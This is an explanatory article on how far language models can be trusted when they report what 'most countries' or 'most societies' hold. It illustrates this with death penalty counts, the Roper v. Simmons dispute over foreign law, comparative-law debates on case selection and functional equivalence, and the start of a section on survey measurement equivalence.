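# Language models as reporters of global moral and legal consensus

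## What a claim about "most societies" asserts

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people ask them whether most societies disapprove of adultery, whether most countries punish blasphemy, or whether most legal systems oblige a bystander to help someone in danger. The chatbot tends to answer with one fluent sentence, usually without listing the countries that support it. How far to trust that sentence depends on exactly what it claims and how the model produced it.

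### Reports of consensus and a model's own view

A *consensus report* is a model's statement about what most societies, countries or legal systems hold, such as its answer to "Do most countries still have the death penalty?" That answer can be checked against the countries' laws. An *own-view answer* is the model's answer about what is right or acceptable, such as its reply to "Is the death penalty wrong?" Counting countries can't settle that question, because majorities can be mistaken. A model may correctly report that most governments permit something and still call it wrong in an own-view answer.

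Many ordinary questions fall somewhere in between. "Is it acceptable to smack a child?" does not specify whose views the answer should represent, and a reply that begins "It is generally considered..." does not make this clear either.

The same ambiguity turns up in research. *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023) tested whether models trained on English had picked up the moral norms of other countries. Ramezani and Xu gave a model an opening such as "In [country] getting a divorce is" and compared how likely it was to continue with "right" or with "wrong". Such a continuation could be either a report of what people in the country think or a verdict on the divorces that happen there. They also tried an opening that names the believers ("People in [country] believe"), but it did not improve their results.

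Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, instead instructed a model to reply as an interviewee of a given age, nationality and sex. Each reply gives the opinion of one imaginary Nigerian or Japanese respondent, so researchers need many replies to say anything about Nigeria or Japan.

### How a model comes to produce the sentence

Developers build a model in two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, they run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. If sentences like "most countries have abolished the death penalty" recur in that text, the probability of such continuations rises. This procedure doesn't require or produce a table that lists each country.

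The scoring method that Ramezani and Xu used makes this concrete. For GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early models from the company OpenAI, they calculated

score = log [ P("right") / P("wrong") ]

where P is the probability of each word as the next one, and they averaged the result over five pairs of opposed endings. Suppose a model gives "right" a probability of 2% and "wrong" a probability of 1%. The score for that pair is then log 2, about 0.69, and a score above zero stands for approval. What the number measures is which word is likelier to follow in a sentence about that country. Whether the answer matches the country's opinion depends entirely on the text that set the probabilities.

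In the second stage, people compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer. Developers often train a separate model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot's model so that its replies score well. This training strongly affects tone, caution and whether a model takes sides on a moral question. It probably does less to improve the accuracy of consensus reports. A rater would need days of legal research to check a claim that "most legal systems" recognise a particular defence to murder, and may prefer a well-written reply whether or not the claim is true.

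Answering from memory therefore differs from counting cases. To count, someone takes a list of countries, establishes the rule in each one and adds up the results. A model answering from memory produces the likely sentence without taking these steps. That sentence may well be true, because the texts the model learned from may be based on somebody's careful count, but it does not include the count itself.

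Ramezani and Xu suspected that GPT-3 had memorised a 2013 Pew Research Center survey of moral attitudes in 40 countries. The model could generate sentences from the survey's website, so the site was in its training text. But the ratings it generated for the countries, and the resulting ranking, differed from Pew's. Current models retain far more than GPT-3, and many can search for a list and work through it step by step. But a reader who sees only the finished sentence often cannot tell whether the model worked through a list or produced the sentence without one.

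### Whose text

A model's memory also depends on who wrote its training text. Social scientists use the label WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) for the populations that research and published text over-represent. Benkler and colleagues apply it to the habit of treating these societies' values as universal. They put the English share of OpenAI's training text at 93%, and Ramezani and Xu likewise report that about 7% of GPT-3's training text was not in English. These shares describe the early 2020s, since later models train on more languages.

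The imbalance exists partly because only about half the world's population had internet access, according to figures Benkler and colleagues cite, and those who had it were mostly younger people. Rich countries have also put more of their books, newspapers and court decisions online, and some languages with tens of millions of speakers have few web pages. Much of the English text about a country like Chad comes from people who do not live there.

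GPT-3's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with moral ratings from English-speaking participants, about half of them in North America and Europe. The correlation was 0.41 with the World Values Survey, which asked people in 55 countries about 19 moral topics. Part of that gap arises because the English-language set included easy items, such as killing people, on which nearly everyone agrees. More tellingly, GPT-3's scores made the death penalty look more acceptable in countries outside the rich West than people there told the surveyors it was. This may be because the score rises when English text mentions a practice together with a country, whatever the inhabitants think. Ramezani and Xu raise that possibility for political violence.

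Around the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the capabilities of language models to those of a "median human". Benkler and colleagues thought this echoed the WEIRD assumption. That reading is a little harsh, since Altman was talking about capability, and his comparison is now only of historical interest. But their worry still applies to consensus reports, because the median view in a mostly English body of text may be far from the median view of humanity.

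### What the claim has to fix

To judge whether "most societies reject X" is true, a reader needs to know the denominator, the unit and the exact norm. The *denominator* is the full set of societies or legal systems that "most" refers to, which might be every country, the members of the United Nations, or only the places a survey covered. The unit matters because a tally can give equal weight to each country, person, culture or legal tradition, and these don't coincide. For example, Ramezani and Xu treat each country as one culture and acknowledge that this hides the cultures within it. The norm needs exact wording because "against the death penalty" could mean opposing it for murder or for every crime, including treason in wartime.

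The claim also depends on the kind of evidence used, because statute, practice and public opinion can conflict within a single country. Algeria has executed nobody for more than three decades, yet its law still provides for the death penalty, and on 1 October 2026 the lower house of its parliament voted to widen the penalty's scope, which Amnesty International's *Algeria* (2026) condemned. The claim also needs a date and a threshold. "Most" ordinarily means more than half, but people also use it to mean something closer to "nearly all", and a claim based on 55% of societies will mislead a listener who takes it in that second sense.

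### The death penalty, counted several ways

The death penalty makes a convenient worked example, and lawyers testing chatbots have used it too. Somebody has already done the counting. Amnesty International's *Death Sentences and Executions 2025* (2026) sorts 199 countries into four groups as of 31 December 2025:

- 113 whose laws provide for the death penalty for no crime at all;
- 9 that keep it only for exceptional crimes, such as those under military law;
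- 23 that keep it for ordinary crimes such as murder but are "abolitionist in practice";
- 54 "retentionist" countries, which keep it for ordinary crimes and do not meet the test for abolition in practice.

To meet that test, a country must have gone at least ten years without an execution, and Amnesty must believe that it has a policy or settled practice of not executing. The second condition is a judgement, so a country can go a decade without an execution and remain on the retentionist list. Amnesty campaigns for abolition and says so in the report. The report's denominator is the 193 members of the United Nations plus the Cook Islands, Kosovo, Niue, Palestine, Taiwan and Vatican City.

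The sums below convert counts of countries into numbers of people by adding up the 2026 populations in Worldometer's *Population by country*, which uses United Nations estimates. The world total of 8.30 billion comes from *All countries*, a table by INED, France's national institute for demographic studies, which also uses UN data.

| Reading of "against the death penalty" | Countries, of 199 | Share of countries | Share of the world's people |
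| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abolished in law for all crimes | 113 | 57% | 21% |
| Abolished in law or practice | 145 | 73% | 33% |
| No known execution in 2025 | 182 | 91% | 70% |

"Most of the world has abolished the death penalty" is true if the world means countries and false if it means people. About 1.76 billion people live in abolitionist countries on the strict reading, and about 2.74 billion on the wide one. The 54 retentionist countries have about 5.55 billion people, or 67%. Even when counting only countries, the answer can depend on the threshold. If "most" requires two thirds, the 113 countries that count as abolitionist on the strict reading are too few, while the 145 on the wide reading are enough.

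India and China strongly affect the figures in the last column because together they have 2.89 billion inhabitants, more than all 145 countries in the second row. Just over half of the people outside India and China live in countries that have abolished the death penalty in law or practice. India accounts for nearly half of the increase from 33% to 70% in the bottom row, since its courts passed 128 death sentences in 2025 but it carried out no known executions. "Most people live in a retentionist country" and "most people live in a country that executed nobody last year" are both correct.

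None of these shares measures opinion. Voters in India and Japan live under laws that retain the death penalty, whatever they think of it, so a claim that most people *support* the death penalty would need surveys.

Even when countries are the unit, the answer depends on which evidence is used. The Second Optional Protocol, which supplements the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, is the main worldwide treaty for abolishing the death penalty. It had 92 parties at the end of 2025, a minority (46%) of the 199 countries. Sierra Leone has since joined, according to EEAS's *European and World Day against the Death Penalty, 10 October 2026* (2026), a joint statement by the European Union and the Council of Europe, but this addition still leaves the parties in the minority.

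Votes at the United Nations give a higher figure. On 13 November 2026, 133 of the 193 member states (69%) voted for a draft General Assembly resolution calling for a moratorium on executions, 33 voted against and 16 abstained (Singh, 2026, *India votes against UN resolution on death penalty moratorium*). However, a moratorium only pauses executions, and voting for one does not change a state's own law. The Maldives voted against the resolution, although it is listed as abolitionist in practice.

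The Gambia shows how far the measures can diverge within one country. It is a party to the treaty, and in March 2025 it removed the death penalty for murder and treason. But other statutes still provide for the penalty, the courts passed three death sentences that year, and Amnesty International lists the country as retentionist. A model could reasonably classify the country either way, depending on whether its training data covered only the treaty or only the sentences.

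The date makes little difference here over a single year. Lebanon was on the retentionist list at the end of 2025, and its parliament abolished the penalty the following August, as ABC News' *Lebanon abolishes death penalty in landmark parliament vote* (2026) reported. That October, Burkina Faso's parliament voted to bring the penalty back for crimes including terrorism, espionage and treason. Associated Press' *Burkina Faso's parliament unanimously votes to reinstate the death penalty* (2026) describes this as ending an abolition in force since 2018, whereas Amnesty International had listed the country among the nine that kept the penalty for exceptional crimes. Changes of this size leave the 113 well above half. Over decades, the date can change whether a majority has abolished the penalty. In 1977 only 16 countries had abolished it for all crimes, and a model's training text can include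 documents from any year since then.

The result changes again if the units are smaller than countries. The United States counts as one retentionist country, but only eleven of its fifty states carried out executions in 2025, according to Amnesty International's *Death penalty in 2025* (2026).

Narrowing the denominator to one group of countries has the largest effect. Among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which stretches from North America to Central Asia, only Belarus and the United States were on the retentionist list at the end of 2025. Among the 22 members of the League of Arab States, 17 were. Someone who takes examples from only one of these groups will find either that abolition is close to universal or that most countries keep the death penalty, depending on the group.

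## Comparative law on choosing which countries to count

Whoever chooses which countries to count can often determine the answer, and lawyers were debating this problem long before chatbots existed. Comparative lawyers, who study legal systems side by side, call the choice of which countries to examine when making a claim about many *case selection*. *Cherry-picking* means citing the countries that support a conclusion and leaving out those that do not. The best-known dispute over cherry-picking arose from a murder in Missouri.

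### Roper v. Simmons

In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Constitution forbids executing anyone for a crime committed before the age of 18. Christopher Simmons was 17 when he broke into Shirley Crook's house, tied her up and threw her off a railway bridge, and a jury had recommended death. The Eighth Amendment bans "cruel and unusual punishments", and the Court interprets those words by society's "evolving standards of decency", so the justices look for a consensus.

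The U.S. Supreme Court looked first at American law. It counted 30 states that barred the juvenile death penalty, including 12 with no death penalty at all and 18 that exempted people under 18. The other 20 allowed it, but Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, noted that even these states rarely used it. He added that, in the justices' own judgment, immaturity makes a young offender less blameworthy.

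Kennedy turned to other countries only after this. The United States, he wrote, was the only country that still officially sanctioned the death penalty for juvenile offenders. Every country except the United States and Somalia had ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which prohibits the practice. China, Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Yemen and the Democratic Republic of Congo had also executed juvenile offenders since 1990, but all had since abolished or publicly disavowed the practice.

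Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, pointed out that most other countries reject the American rule that keeps illegally obtained evidence out of court, that many let the state fund religious schools, and that only six countries, including the United States, allowed abortion on demand until the foetus could survive outside the womb. The Court had not changed American law to match other countries on any of these issues. He wrote that citing foreign law when it agrees with you and ignoring it otherwise "is not reasoned decisionmaking, but sophistry".

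Scalia objected to the Court consulting foreign law on some questions and not others. On this question, Kennedy did not pick only the countries that agreed with him, since his claim covered every country in the world and a single counterexample would have refuted it. Scalia did have a good point, though, that the majority checked whether American states really executed juveniles but took foreign governments at their word. A government's practice can differ from its word, as when Iran hanged Delara Darabi in 2009 for a killing that took place when she was 17.

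The older cases that Kennedy cited are easier to criticise. One referred to "the civilized nations of the world", another to 60 "major nations" surveyed in 1965, and a third to countries sharing an "Anglo-American heritage" together with the "leading members of the Western European community". Each phrase defines a different group of countries to count, and somebody had to decide which nations were civilised, major or leading.

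Six months after the ruling, at John Roberts's confirmation hearing for Chief Justice, Senator Jon Kyl complained about Roper and asked him what role foreign law should have (Senate Judiciary Committee 2005). Roberts declined to discuss any particular case but raised two concerns about using foreign decisions as precedent. The first was that German judges, for example, are not appointed by an American president or confirmed by the Senate. The second was that foreign law gives a judge too much freedom, because "you can find anything you want" in places like France, Somalia or Indonesia. He compared it to "looking out over a crowd and picking out your friends". Scalia had used the same image in Roper to criticize the majority's choice of psychological studies.

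Roberts's comparison works well against a claim that some respected court agrees, but less well against a claim about most countries, provided that whoever makes the claim has looked at all the countries.

### Confirmation and proof

The best reply to Scalia and Roberts is that the majority used foreign law only to confirm a conclusion it had already reached. Kennedy wrote that world opinion was "not controlling" but gave "respected and significant confirmation". *Foreign Jurisprudence-To Cite or Not to Cite* goes further and treats the foreign references as "simply parenthetical departures". Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's dissent gives this view some support. Calabresi (2005), in *The Supreme Court and foreign sources of law*, sets her words beside Kennedy's. She too thought that American values could be expected to overlap with those of other countries. Both justices accepted that foreign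 law was relevant but reached opposite results, so it is unlikely to have dictated either one.

Ernest Young, in *Foreign Law and the Denominator Problem* (2005), did not accept the reply. He asked what foreign confirmation added if the conclusion would stand without it. He suspected that it mattered a lot, because the domestic consensus was so weak. The twenty states that allowed the juvenile death penalty held 42% of the American population. Young argued that foreign countries "swell the denominator". The twenty states were 39% of the 51 American jurisdictions (the states plus Washington, D.C.), a substantial minority. Counting the 190 other countries then in the United Nations reduces their share to about 8%.

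A second dispute about the denominator concerned only US states. Scalia thought the 12 states without a death penalty should not count, because they had never had to decide whether juveniles deserved an exemption. A majority of all 50 states prohibited juvenile executions, but 20 of the 38 states with a death penalty (53%) allowed them. Young noted that the same exclusion would also remove many of the foreign countries.

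He also distinguished counting countries from weighing their reasons. A judge can learn from one well-argued foreign decision even if every other country disagrees with it. He thought the majority in Roper cared mainly that other countries had abolished the juvenile death penalty and hardly asked why.

Confirmation is worth something only if the check could have failed and the failure would have counted against the conclusion. Scalia's examples suggest that the Court does not usually let foreign law count against its conclusions. This is an objection to how judges used the count, which was accurate as a statement of official positions. A consensus report also can't reply that foreign law only confirms a conclusion reached independently. When the claim is simply that most countries forbid something, the countries' laws are the evidence for it.

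### Hirschl's rules for choosing cases

Ran Hirschl, who taught law and political science at the University of Toronto, thought scholars chose countries no more carefully than judges did. According to the abstract of his 2005 article on case selection (reproduced by the Comparative Law Blog, 2006), the field had produced useful concepts but had mostly failed at controlled comparison, which supports conclusions about cause and effect.

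The memorial essay *Ran Hirschl and the Possibility of a More Rigorous Comparative Constitutional Law* (Abraham, 2026) covers the four kinds of work that Hirschl distinguished. Some scholars describe a single foreign system without comparing it to others. Judges mostly consult foreign law to reflect on their own, usually from the same few stable democracies and with little interest in the context. Other scholars describe a concept such as equality across many systems in order to refine it. The fourth kind, which Hirschl valued most, tests explanations of why legal systems differ. He argued that different purposes require different methods of choosing countries, and he borrowed five such methods from social science. The examples below come from Abraham's essay.

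| Principle | Example | What it can support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most similar cases: alike in most respects, but with different outcomes | Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia, which have related cultures and became democracies around the same time, but whose courts gained different degrees of independence | That a remaining difference, here political conditions, explains the outcomes |
| Most different cases: unlike in most respects, but sharing one factor | Chile and Türkiye, which both went through military rule | That the shared factor explains a shared result, such as judges deferring to the government |
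| Prototypical cases: a typical member of each legal family | The US Supreme Court for common law, France's Cour de cassation for civil law, the European Court of Justice for supranational law | A claim about each family, if its members really resemble the example |
| Most difficult cases: the evidence likeliest to defeat a theory | *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation ruling, as a test of the theory that American courts cannot bring about major social change | More confidence in a theory that survives |
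| Outlier cases: those that existing theories cannot explain | Israel, where constitutional review arrived in 1995 without a change of regime | A new theory, to be tested elsewhere |

None of these designs measures what proportion of countries follow a rule. A study of three East Asian courts may show why judges become independent, but not how many countries have independent judges. Prototypes come closest, since each one stands for a whole family of countries, but the result depends on how typical they are. A difficult case can also help indirectly. If even Iran and Saudi Arabia had renounced juvenile executions, milder governments probably had too.

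To support a claim about "most" countries, a researcher has to check all of them or a random sample. Suppose a researcher checks 50 of the 199 countries on Amnesty International's list and finds some rule in 35. If the 50 were chosen at random, the true share probably lies between about 59% and 81%, at 95% confidence. If the researcher picked them by hand, the sample shows only that at least 35 of the 199 countries have the rule and at least 15 do not, so the true share could be anywhere from 18% to 92%.

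In his 2014 book *Comparative Matters*, Hirschl objected that the field presents general lessons while looking almost exclusively at about "a dozen liberal democracies", or roughly 6% of 199 countries. The selection is also biased, because in his view scholars favour these countries partly for the values they associate with the West. He thought the excuse for this narrow focus was disappearing. In 1667 Leibniz imagined a "theatre of the legal world" that would hold the laws of all peoples, and by 2016 Hirschl could write that scholars had easy access to the constitutional law of virtually every country.

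### What the critics accepted

Vicki Jackson, in *Comparative Constitutional Law, Legal Realism, and Empirical Legal Science* (2016), agreed with Hirschl about case selection and about looking beyond the West. She wanted a warmer welcome for scholars who know only a little foreign law, since thirty years earlier most American scholars did not mention any. Her more substantial warning was that the large databases that make complete counts possible consist of formal legal texts, so they favour the law that is easiest to classify and contain less about what officials do. This is close to Scalia's point about paper promises, though Jackson did not object to looking abroad. She also reminded Hirschl that legal reasoning is sometimes about rights rather than causes, since torture, for example, would violate human dignity even if it left most people better off.

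Katharine Young, in *On What Matters in Comparative Constitutional Law* (2016), noticed that Hirschl defines "comparative" with great care and "constitutional" hardly at all. A constitution may mean the document, or it may include the doctrines, institutions and habits that have grown up around it. Two researchers could cover every country on earth and still disagree about the total because one read only the documents. (Whether the rules they found are comparable is a further problem.)

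The sharpest critic was Armin von Bogdandy, in *Comparative Constitutional Law as a Social Science?* (2016). He doubted that anyone can often isolate a cause in something as complex as constitutional law, though he accepted one example, the judiciary of the former Czechoslovakia, where only Slovakia introduced judicial self-government after the break-up. He also noted that Hirschl considered only texts in English, despite criticizing Western bias, and complained that the book gives courts no guidance on what to do about Scalia's charge of "cherry picking".

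Most of this criticism is aimed at Hirschl's hopes for causal explanation. A consensus report does not need causal explanation, because one can establish that most countries ban a practice without knowing why. The critics did not refute the basic demand that anyone who generalises about many legal systems should be able to say which ones they looked at and why.

### A court with a fixed denominator

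Von Bogdandy also objected that Hirschl classed the European Court of Human Rights as a foreign court. It isn't foreign to its member states, because their own parliaments approved the treaty it applies. The treaty also gives the court a set of countries to count that is fixed before any dispute begins, which the American justices lacked. The court regularly asks how many member states share a rule. If they broadly agree, it tends to allow a dissenting state a narrower "margin of appreciation", the court's term for a state's freedom to go its own way.

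The court used this method in *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010). Three women had travelled from Ireland to England for abortions when Irish law allowed abortion only to save the woman's life. The court found that A could have had an abortion on grounds of health and well-being in about 40 of its 47 member states (85%), and B on grounds of well-being in about 35 (74%). Either could have had one on request, within time limits, in about 30 (64%). Only Andorra, Malta and San Marino had stricter laws than Ireland. The Irish government had argued that there was no European consensus, but the court rejected this because of these figures. The judges saw no need to look at trends outside Europe.

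A and B lost anyway, by 11 votes to 6. The majority held that the consensus did not decisively narrow Ireland's margin, because European states had not agreed on when life begins and the judges thought they could not separate that question from the woman's rights. They also gave weight to the fact that Irish women could lawfully travel abroad for an abortion. (C won because Ireland gave her no workable way to find out whether she qualified for a lawful abortion at home.) The six dissenters thought it dangerous to let one country's moral views override a consensus that the court had just found. Both sides could argue about what followed from the count because the judgment stated it.

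The Strasbourg court's method is less consistent than this case suggests. The court has never set the share of states that makes a consensus, and it gives San Marino the same weight as Germany. It also hasn't always limited its comparison to Council of Europe states. In *Christine Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (2002), on the legal recognition of transgender people, it gave less weight to the lack of a common European approach than to a "continuing international trend". But readers can see this choice in the judgment and object to it.

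### A sample that nobody chose

A language model that answers from memory about "most countries" also relies on a selection of countries, the ones its training text happens to cover well. That selection came from authors writing about what interested them and developers filtering the results, and nobody made it with the question in mind. On the duty to rescue a stranger, for example, how much France counts relative to Chad depends on the volume of text about each, because no one chose the weights.

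A made-up example shows how far this could distort an answer. Suppose ten of 100 countries produce 80% of the text about a certain rule, and all ten have the rule. Of the other 90 countries, 27 have it, so the true share is 37%. But if the text about each country reflects that country's law and the other 90 contribute equally, 86% of the text describes a country with the rule. Collecting ten times as much text in the same proportions would not change the 86%.

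The example probably overstates the problem for well-known topics, because real models do not simply tally their training text and can repeat a published count. A model would very likely handle Kennedy's claim about juvenile executions correctly. The danger is greater when nobody has counted the countries that follow a rule, because the model must then rely on whatever lawyers in individual countries happened to publish. Hirschl's complaint applies fully in those cases, since a model that learns comparative law from scholars who studied a dozen democracies inherits their case selection. Von Bogdandy's remark about relying on English applies as well.

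The accusation of bad faith is harder to make against a language model. Roberts imagined a judge who deliberately looks for countries that support his view, but a model can produce an equally lopsided list without preferring any outcome. Even if a developer shows convincingly that a model has no preference about the death penalty, its account of the world's laws may still lean towards the countries that publish most. The user may also have a motive, and can rephrase a question until the model agrees.

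Bias in which countries get counted is easier to check in a model than in a judge. Scalia had to infer selective use of foreign law from a few cases decided over decades. A researcher can ask a model about hundreds of rules for which reliable counts exist, vary the wording, and see whether the errors lean towards the countries with the most text.

A language model's claim that "most legal systems" have a rule is much harder to check than a list of countries. Scalia could attack Kennedy's list because he could read it, but the model's claim names no countries to dispute. Even when a developer publishes the training text, it is hard to tell which documents made a particular sentence likely. Asking the model for examples afterwards helps less than it seems to, because it may name ten countries that do have the rule and leave out those that don't. Asking which countries lack the rule, and how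 many the model has not accounted for, reveals more.

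## Comparative law on whether the rules counted are the same

A researcher who checks every country can still get the wrong total by treating two different rules as one, or by missing a rule because it has another name. If a careless driver injures a pedestrian in England, the pedestrian can sue the driver under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. In New Zealand, an accident insurance scheme pays the pedestrian instead. New Zealand therefore counts as a country where the victim gets compensation, but not as one where the victim sues for it.

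Comparative lawyers handle such cases through *functional equivalence*, the idea that rules in two legal systems can be compared, even if they take different forms, when they solve the same practical problem. They have argued for decades about how much one can conclude from such comparisons.

### The functional method

The method goes back to the 1920s and the German jurist Ernst Rabel, one of the scholars whom an international institute asked to draft a uniform law for cross-border sales. Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz later set it out in a short textbook chapter, which supporters and opponents both treat as the standard account. Brand (2007), in *Conceptual Comparisons*, breaks it into three steps:

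1. Choose a practical problem. Zweigert and Kötz advise against asking what formalities a foreign law requires for a sales contract, because it may not rely on formalities. They would ask how it protects people from being held to an agreement they did not seriously intend.
2. Find out how each legal system deals with that problem. The solution may lie in another branch of law, or outside the law altogether.
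3. List the similarities and differences between the solutions, explain them and evaluate them.

The problem serves as the *tertium comparationis*, the common point that makes two things comparable. German law does not have "consideration", the English rule that a promise binds only if the other side gives something in return. But it requires a notary for the promise of a gift, which also stops people from binding themselves on impulse.

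Zweigert and Kötz added a *presumption of similarity*, the working assumption that different legal systems reach similar practical results. They thought that systems with very different histories and concepts solve everyday problems in much the same way, "even as to detail". The presumption sometimes works well. *The Functional Method of Comparative Law* (Michaels, 2006) gives the example of ownership, which passes to the buyer on agreement in some systems and on delivery in others. Although the rules look opposed, courts decide particular disputes in remarkably similar ways.

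Zweigert and Kötz also used the presumption of similarity to check results. A researcher who finds similar outcomes can "rest content", while one who finds great differences should look again. Rechecking only findings of difference biases the method toward similarity. Suppose two systems really do differ, and each round of research has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that they match. Repeating the research after each finding of difference, up to three rounds in all, raises the chance of error from 10% to 27% (1 − 0.9³) if the rounds are independent.

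Zweigert and Kötz did not extend the presumption to areas of law marked by strong moral or political views. This limit matters for consensus reports because people ask what "most societies" think about subjects in those areas, such as abortion and blasphemy.

### What "function" means

Michaels complained that comparative lawyers use the word "function" in several incompatible senses, often without noticing. He separated seven.

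| Concept | What the function of a law is | Its main difficulty or strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finalism | The purpose that belongs to its nature, as in Aristotle | Depends on accepting Aristotle's metaphysics |
| Adaptionism | Its contribution to a society's evolution | Assumes that societies progress along a set path |
| Classical functionalism | The social need it meets, whatever its makers intended | Tends to explain laws by needs and needs by laws |
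| Instrumentalism | The goal that lawmakers use it to reach | Overrates how well laws steer societies |
| Refined functionalism | An effect that research must establish, including effects nobody intended | Strong as criticism, weaker as a method |
| Epistemological functionalism | A relation between a problem and a response, with no claim about the law's essence | Promising, though law may lack the regularity of mathematics |
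| Equivalence functionalism | One possible response to a problem that had others | The most robust, because it claims least |

Michaels recommended the last one, which he took mainly from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. It doesn't require that a problem cause a particular law, or that a society need the law it has. Tort law and accident insurance, for example, are equivalent only as ways of compensating victims. They differ in how far they deter bad driving, what they cost and what jobs they create. Michaels admitted that this makes the presumption of similarity close to a tautology, because if lawyers compare only institutions that respond to the same problem, those institutions are necessarily alike in that respect.

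This version withstands most of the criticism, but the claims it supports can be uninformative. Even if most legal systems have a functional equivalent of tort law, that may tell us very little about what happens to a careless driver. The method also does not show which system is better.

He suggested handling the remaining difficulty by changing the level of description. Every society has to survive, but only societies with capital markets have to protect shareholders. The more specifically a problem is described, the fewer societies have it. Anyone counting countries must therefore decide whether one without shareholders counts as lacking shareholder protection or is left out of the denominator. Scalia raised the same difficulty about American states with no death penalty.

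### What happens when someone breaks a contract

Suppose a builder agrees to build a boathouse and then refuses. The customer could ask a court to order the builder to do the work (*specific performance*) or to pay money for the loss (*damages*). Civil law systems, such as those of France and Germany, are based on codes and owe much to Roman law. Common law systems, such as those of England and most of the United States, grew out of English court decisions. According to Sieg Eiselen of the University of South Africa, civil law starts from specific performance as the natural remedy, whereas common law treats it as exceptional and normally awards damages.

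In *On the Enforcement of Specific Performance in Civil Law Countries*, Lando and Rose (2003) investigated whether the difference survives in practice. They defined specific performance narrowly, as a heavy sanction, such as repeated fines, that continues until the unwilling party performs. They considered only promises to do something, not promises to hand over existing goods, which courts often do enforce.

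Denmark gave the clearest result. Its contract law lets a business customer choose between performance and damages, but under its Code of Procedure the bailiff generally converts a claim for work into money. Danish lawmakers gave up fines and imprisonment as means of coercion in 1916, mainly because they thought it disproportionate to jail someone over a commercial contract. An expert committee reconsidered this in 1989 and found no demand from business for change. Lando and Rose found only a couple of cases in Danish law reports from 1950 to April 2000 in which a commercial buyer of goods had asked for specific performance, and the courts refused every time.

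Under German law, if someone else could do the work, the customer hires them and the bailiff collects the cost from the defendant. If only the defendant can do it, the court can threaten a fine or prison, though not in employment contracts or where the work depends on inspiration. French courts could order the builder to pay the customer a sum that grew until the work was done, but did not enforce this strictly. Lando and Rose had no database for these two countries and relied on legal experts. Most agreed that damages were far more common, but one, Oliver Remien, thought German courts used fines in many areas where nobody else could do the work. The evidence is therefore weaker than for Denmark, and more than twenty years old.

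Lando and Rose also searched cases under the UN convention on international sales, which lets a buyer demand performance but allows courts to refuse if they would refuse under their own law. Of 200 cases that touched on the choice of remedy, only one involved a buyer trying to force delivery. A Russian company had stopped supplying aluminium to buyers in Argentina and Hungary, and the arbitrators declined to order it to resume. Lando and Rose acknowledged that such cases may be rare because the rule is too clear to be worth disputing. A seller who knows that a court could order delivery may also simply deliver.

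With England added, three questions about the same broken contract give three different counts.

| Question | Denmark | Germany | France | England | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the customer have a legal remedy? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Is there a general right to claim performance? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with limits | No | 3 of 4 |
| Do the authorities routinely force an unwilling builder to build? | No | No | No | No | 0 of 4 |

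"Most legal systems enforce promises" is true of these four countries if "enforce" means that a court will do something for the disappointed customer. It misleads anyone who imagines a court making the builder finish the boathouse. "Promises" is too broad as well, since English courts will not normally enforce an informal promise of a gift. (Four European countries could not support a claim about most of the world in any case.)

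Definitions also affect the bottom row. Some civil lawyers use the term specific performance for the customer's right to hire a replacement at the builder's expense, which Lando and Rose classed as damages. Someone using the broader definition could report that German courts regularly enforce performance and still agree with Lando and Rose about what happened in every case.

### Frankenberg and Legrand

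Günter Frankenberg, a German legal scholar, objected to the first step of the method because he thought the supposedly neutral problem comes from the researcher's own legal education. In *Critical Comparisons*, Frankenberg (1985) argued that functionalists look for variations on a theme, using categories "borrowed from the domestic legal system". He found the same habit in textbooks that merely set legal systems side by side. One American casebook on several countries opened nine of its eleven chapters with a US Supreme Court decision.

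He also thought the method made contradictory demands. Zweigert and Kötz wanted solutions "cut loose from their conceptual context", yet they also wanted to explain how each solution met a need in its own society. Besides solving existing problems, law shapes people's ideas of what is normal or fair, and so helps create the interests that functionalists treat as given. The boathouse example is open to this objection because it starts with two individuals, a bargain and a court.

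Pierre Legrand focused on the presumption of similarity. In *The Guile and The Guise* (2021), he argued that the desire for agreement "breeds the expectation of consonance which begets the discovery of consonance". He compared Zweigert and Kötz's researcher to a plumber knocking on a wall to find a pipe he already knows is there. As one example of the result, he cited a scholar's claim that the law on defective goods is "much the same" in Jakarta as in Tucson, Arizona. Legrand went much further than Frankenberg and held that equivalences between legal systems are always make-believe. He is also impatient with counting, and in a 2017 book review, *Law, Comparatism, Epistemic Governance*, he and Glanert mocked surveys that collect "epigrams" about the laws of 14, 79 or 180 countries.

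Michaels replied that the presumption made sense in its time. Zweigert wrote after a war fought in the name of insurmountable differences between peoples, when ordinary lawyers assumed that foreign law was alien. More importantly, Michaels thought the critics had mistaken equivalence in one respect for similarity overall. He accepted that researchers construct the problem they study and that the reasoning is circular, moving from problems to laws and back. He defended the result as one interpretation among several, open to challenge. Stephenson (2025), in *‘Difference’ and ‘Similarity’ in Comparative Law*, also thinks the critics overstate their case, because they confuse levels of abstraction. Two laws can be alike at one level and different at another, so a researcher needs to be good at finding both similarities and differences.

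Frankenberg's objection seems right about where the questions come from, but a researcher can partly answer it by asking several questions, including some that foreign lawyers propose. Legrand's objection is too sweeping, because a count of countries that executed someone last year depends little on the researcher's legal culture. It is much stronger against a count of countries that have "the rule of law", a phrase that he traces to English institutions and says has no translation in French or German. Functional research has also sometimes revealed differences. Lando and Rose found the gap between Danish contract law and Danish practice by asking what happens to the customer.

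### The same problem in surveys

Survey researchers have a similar problem when they ask people in many countries to rate an act or a belief, and they have developed statistical tests for it. They call the property they want *measurement equivalence*, or measurement invariance. The usual model treats each answer as

answer = a + b × attitude + error

where *attitude* is the underlying opinion that several questions are supposed to measure, *a* is the baseline for a question and *b* is how strongly the answer rises with the attitude. There are three levels of equivalence:

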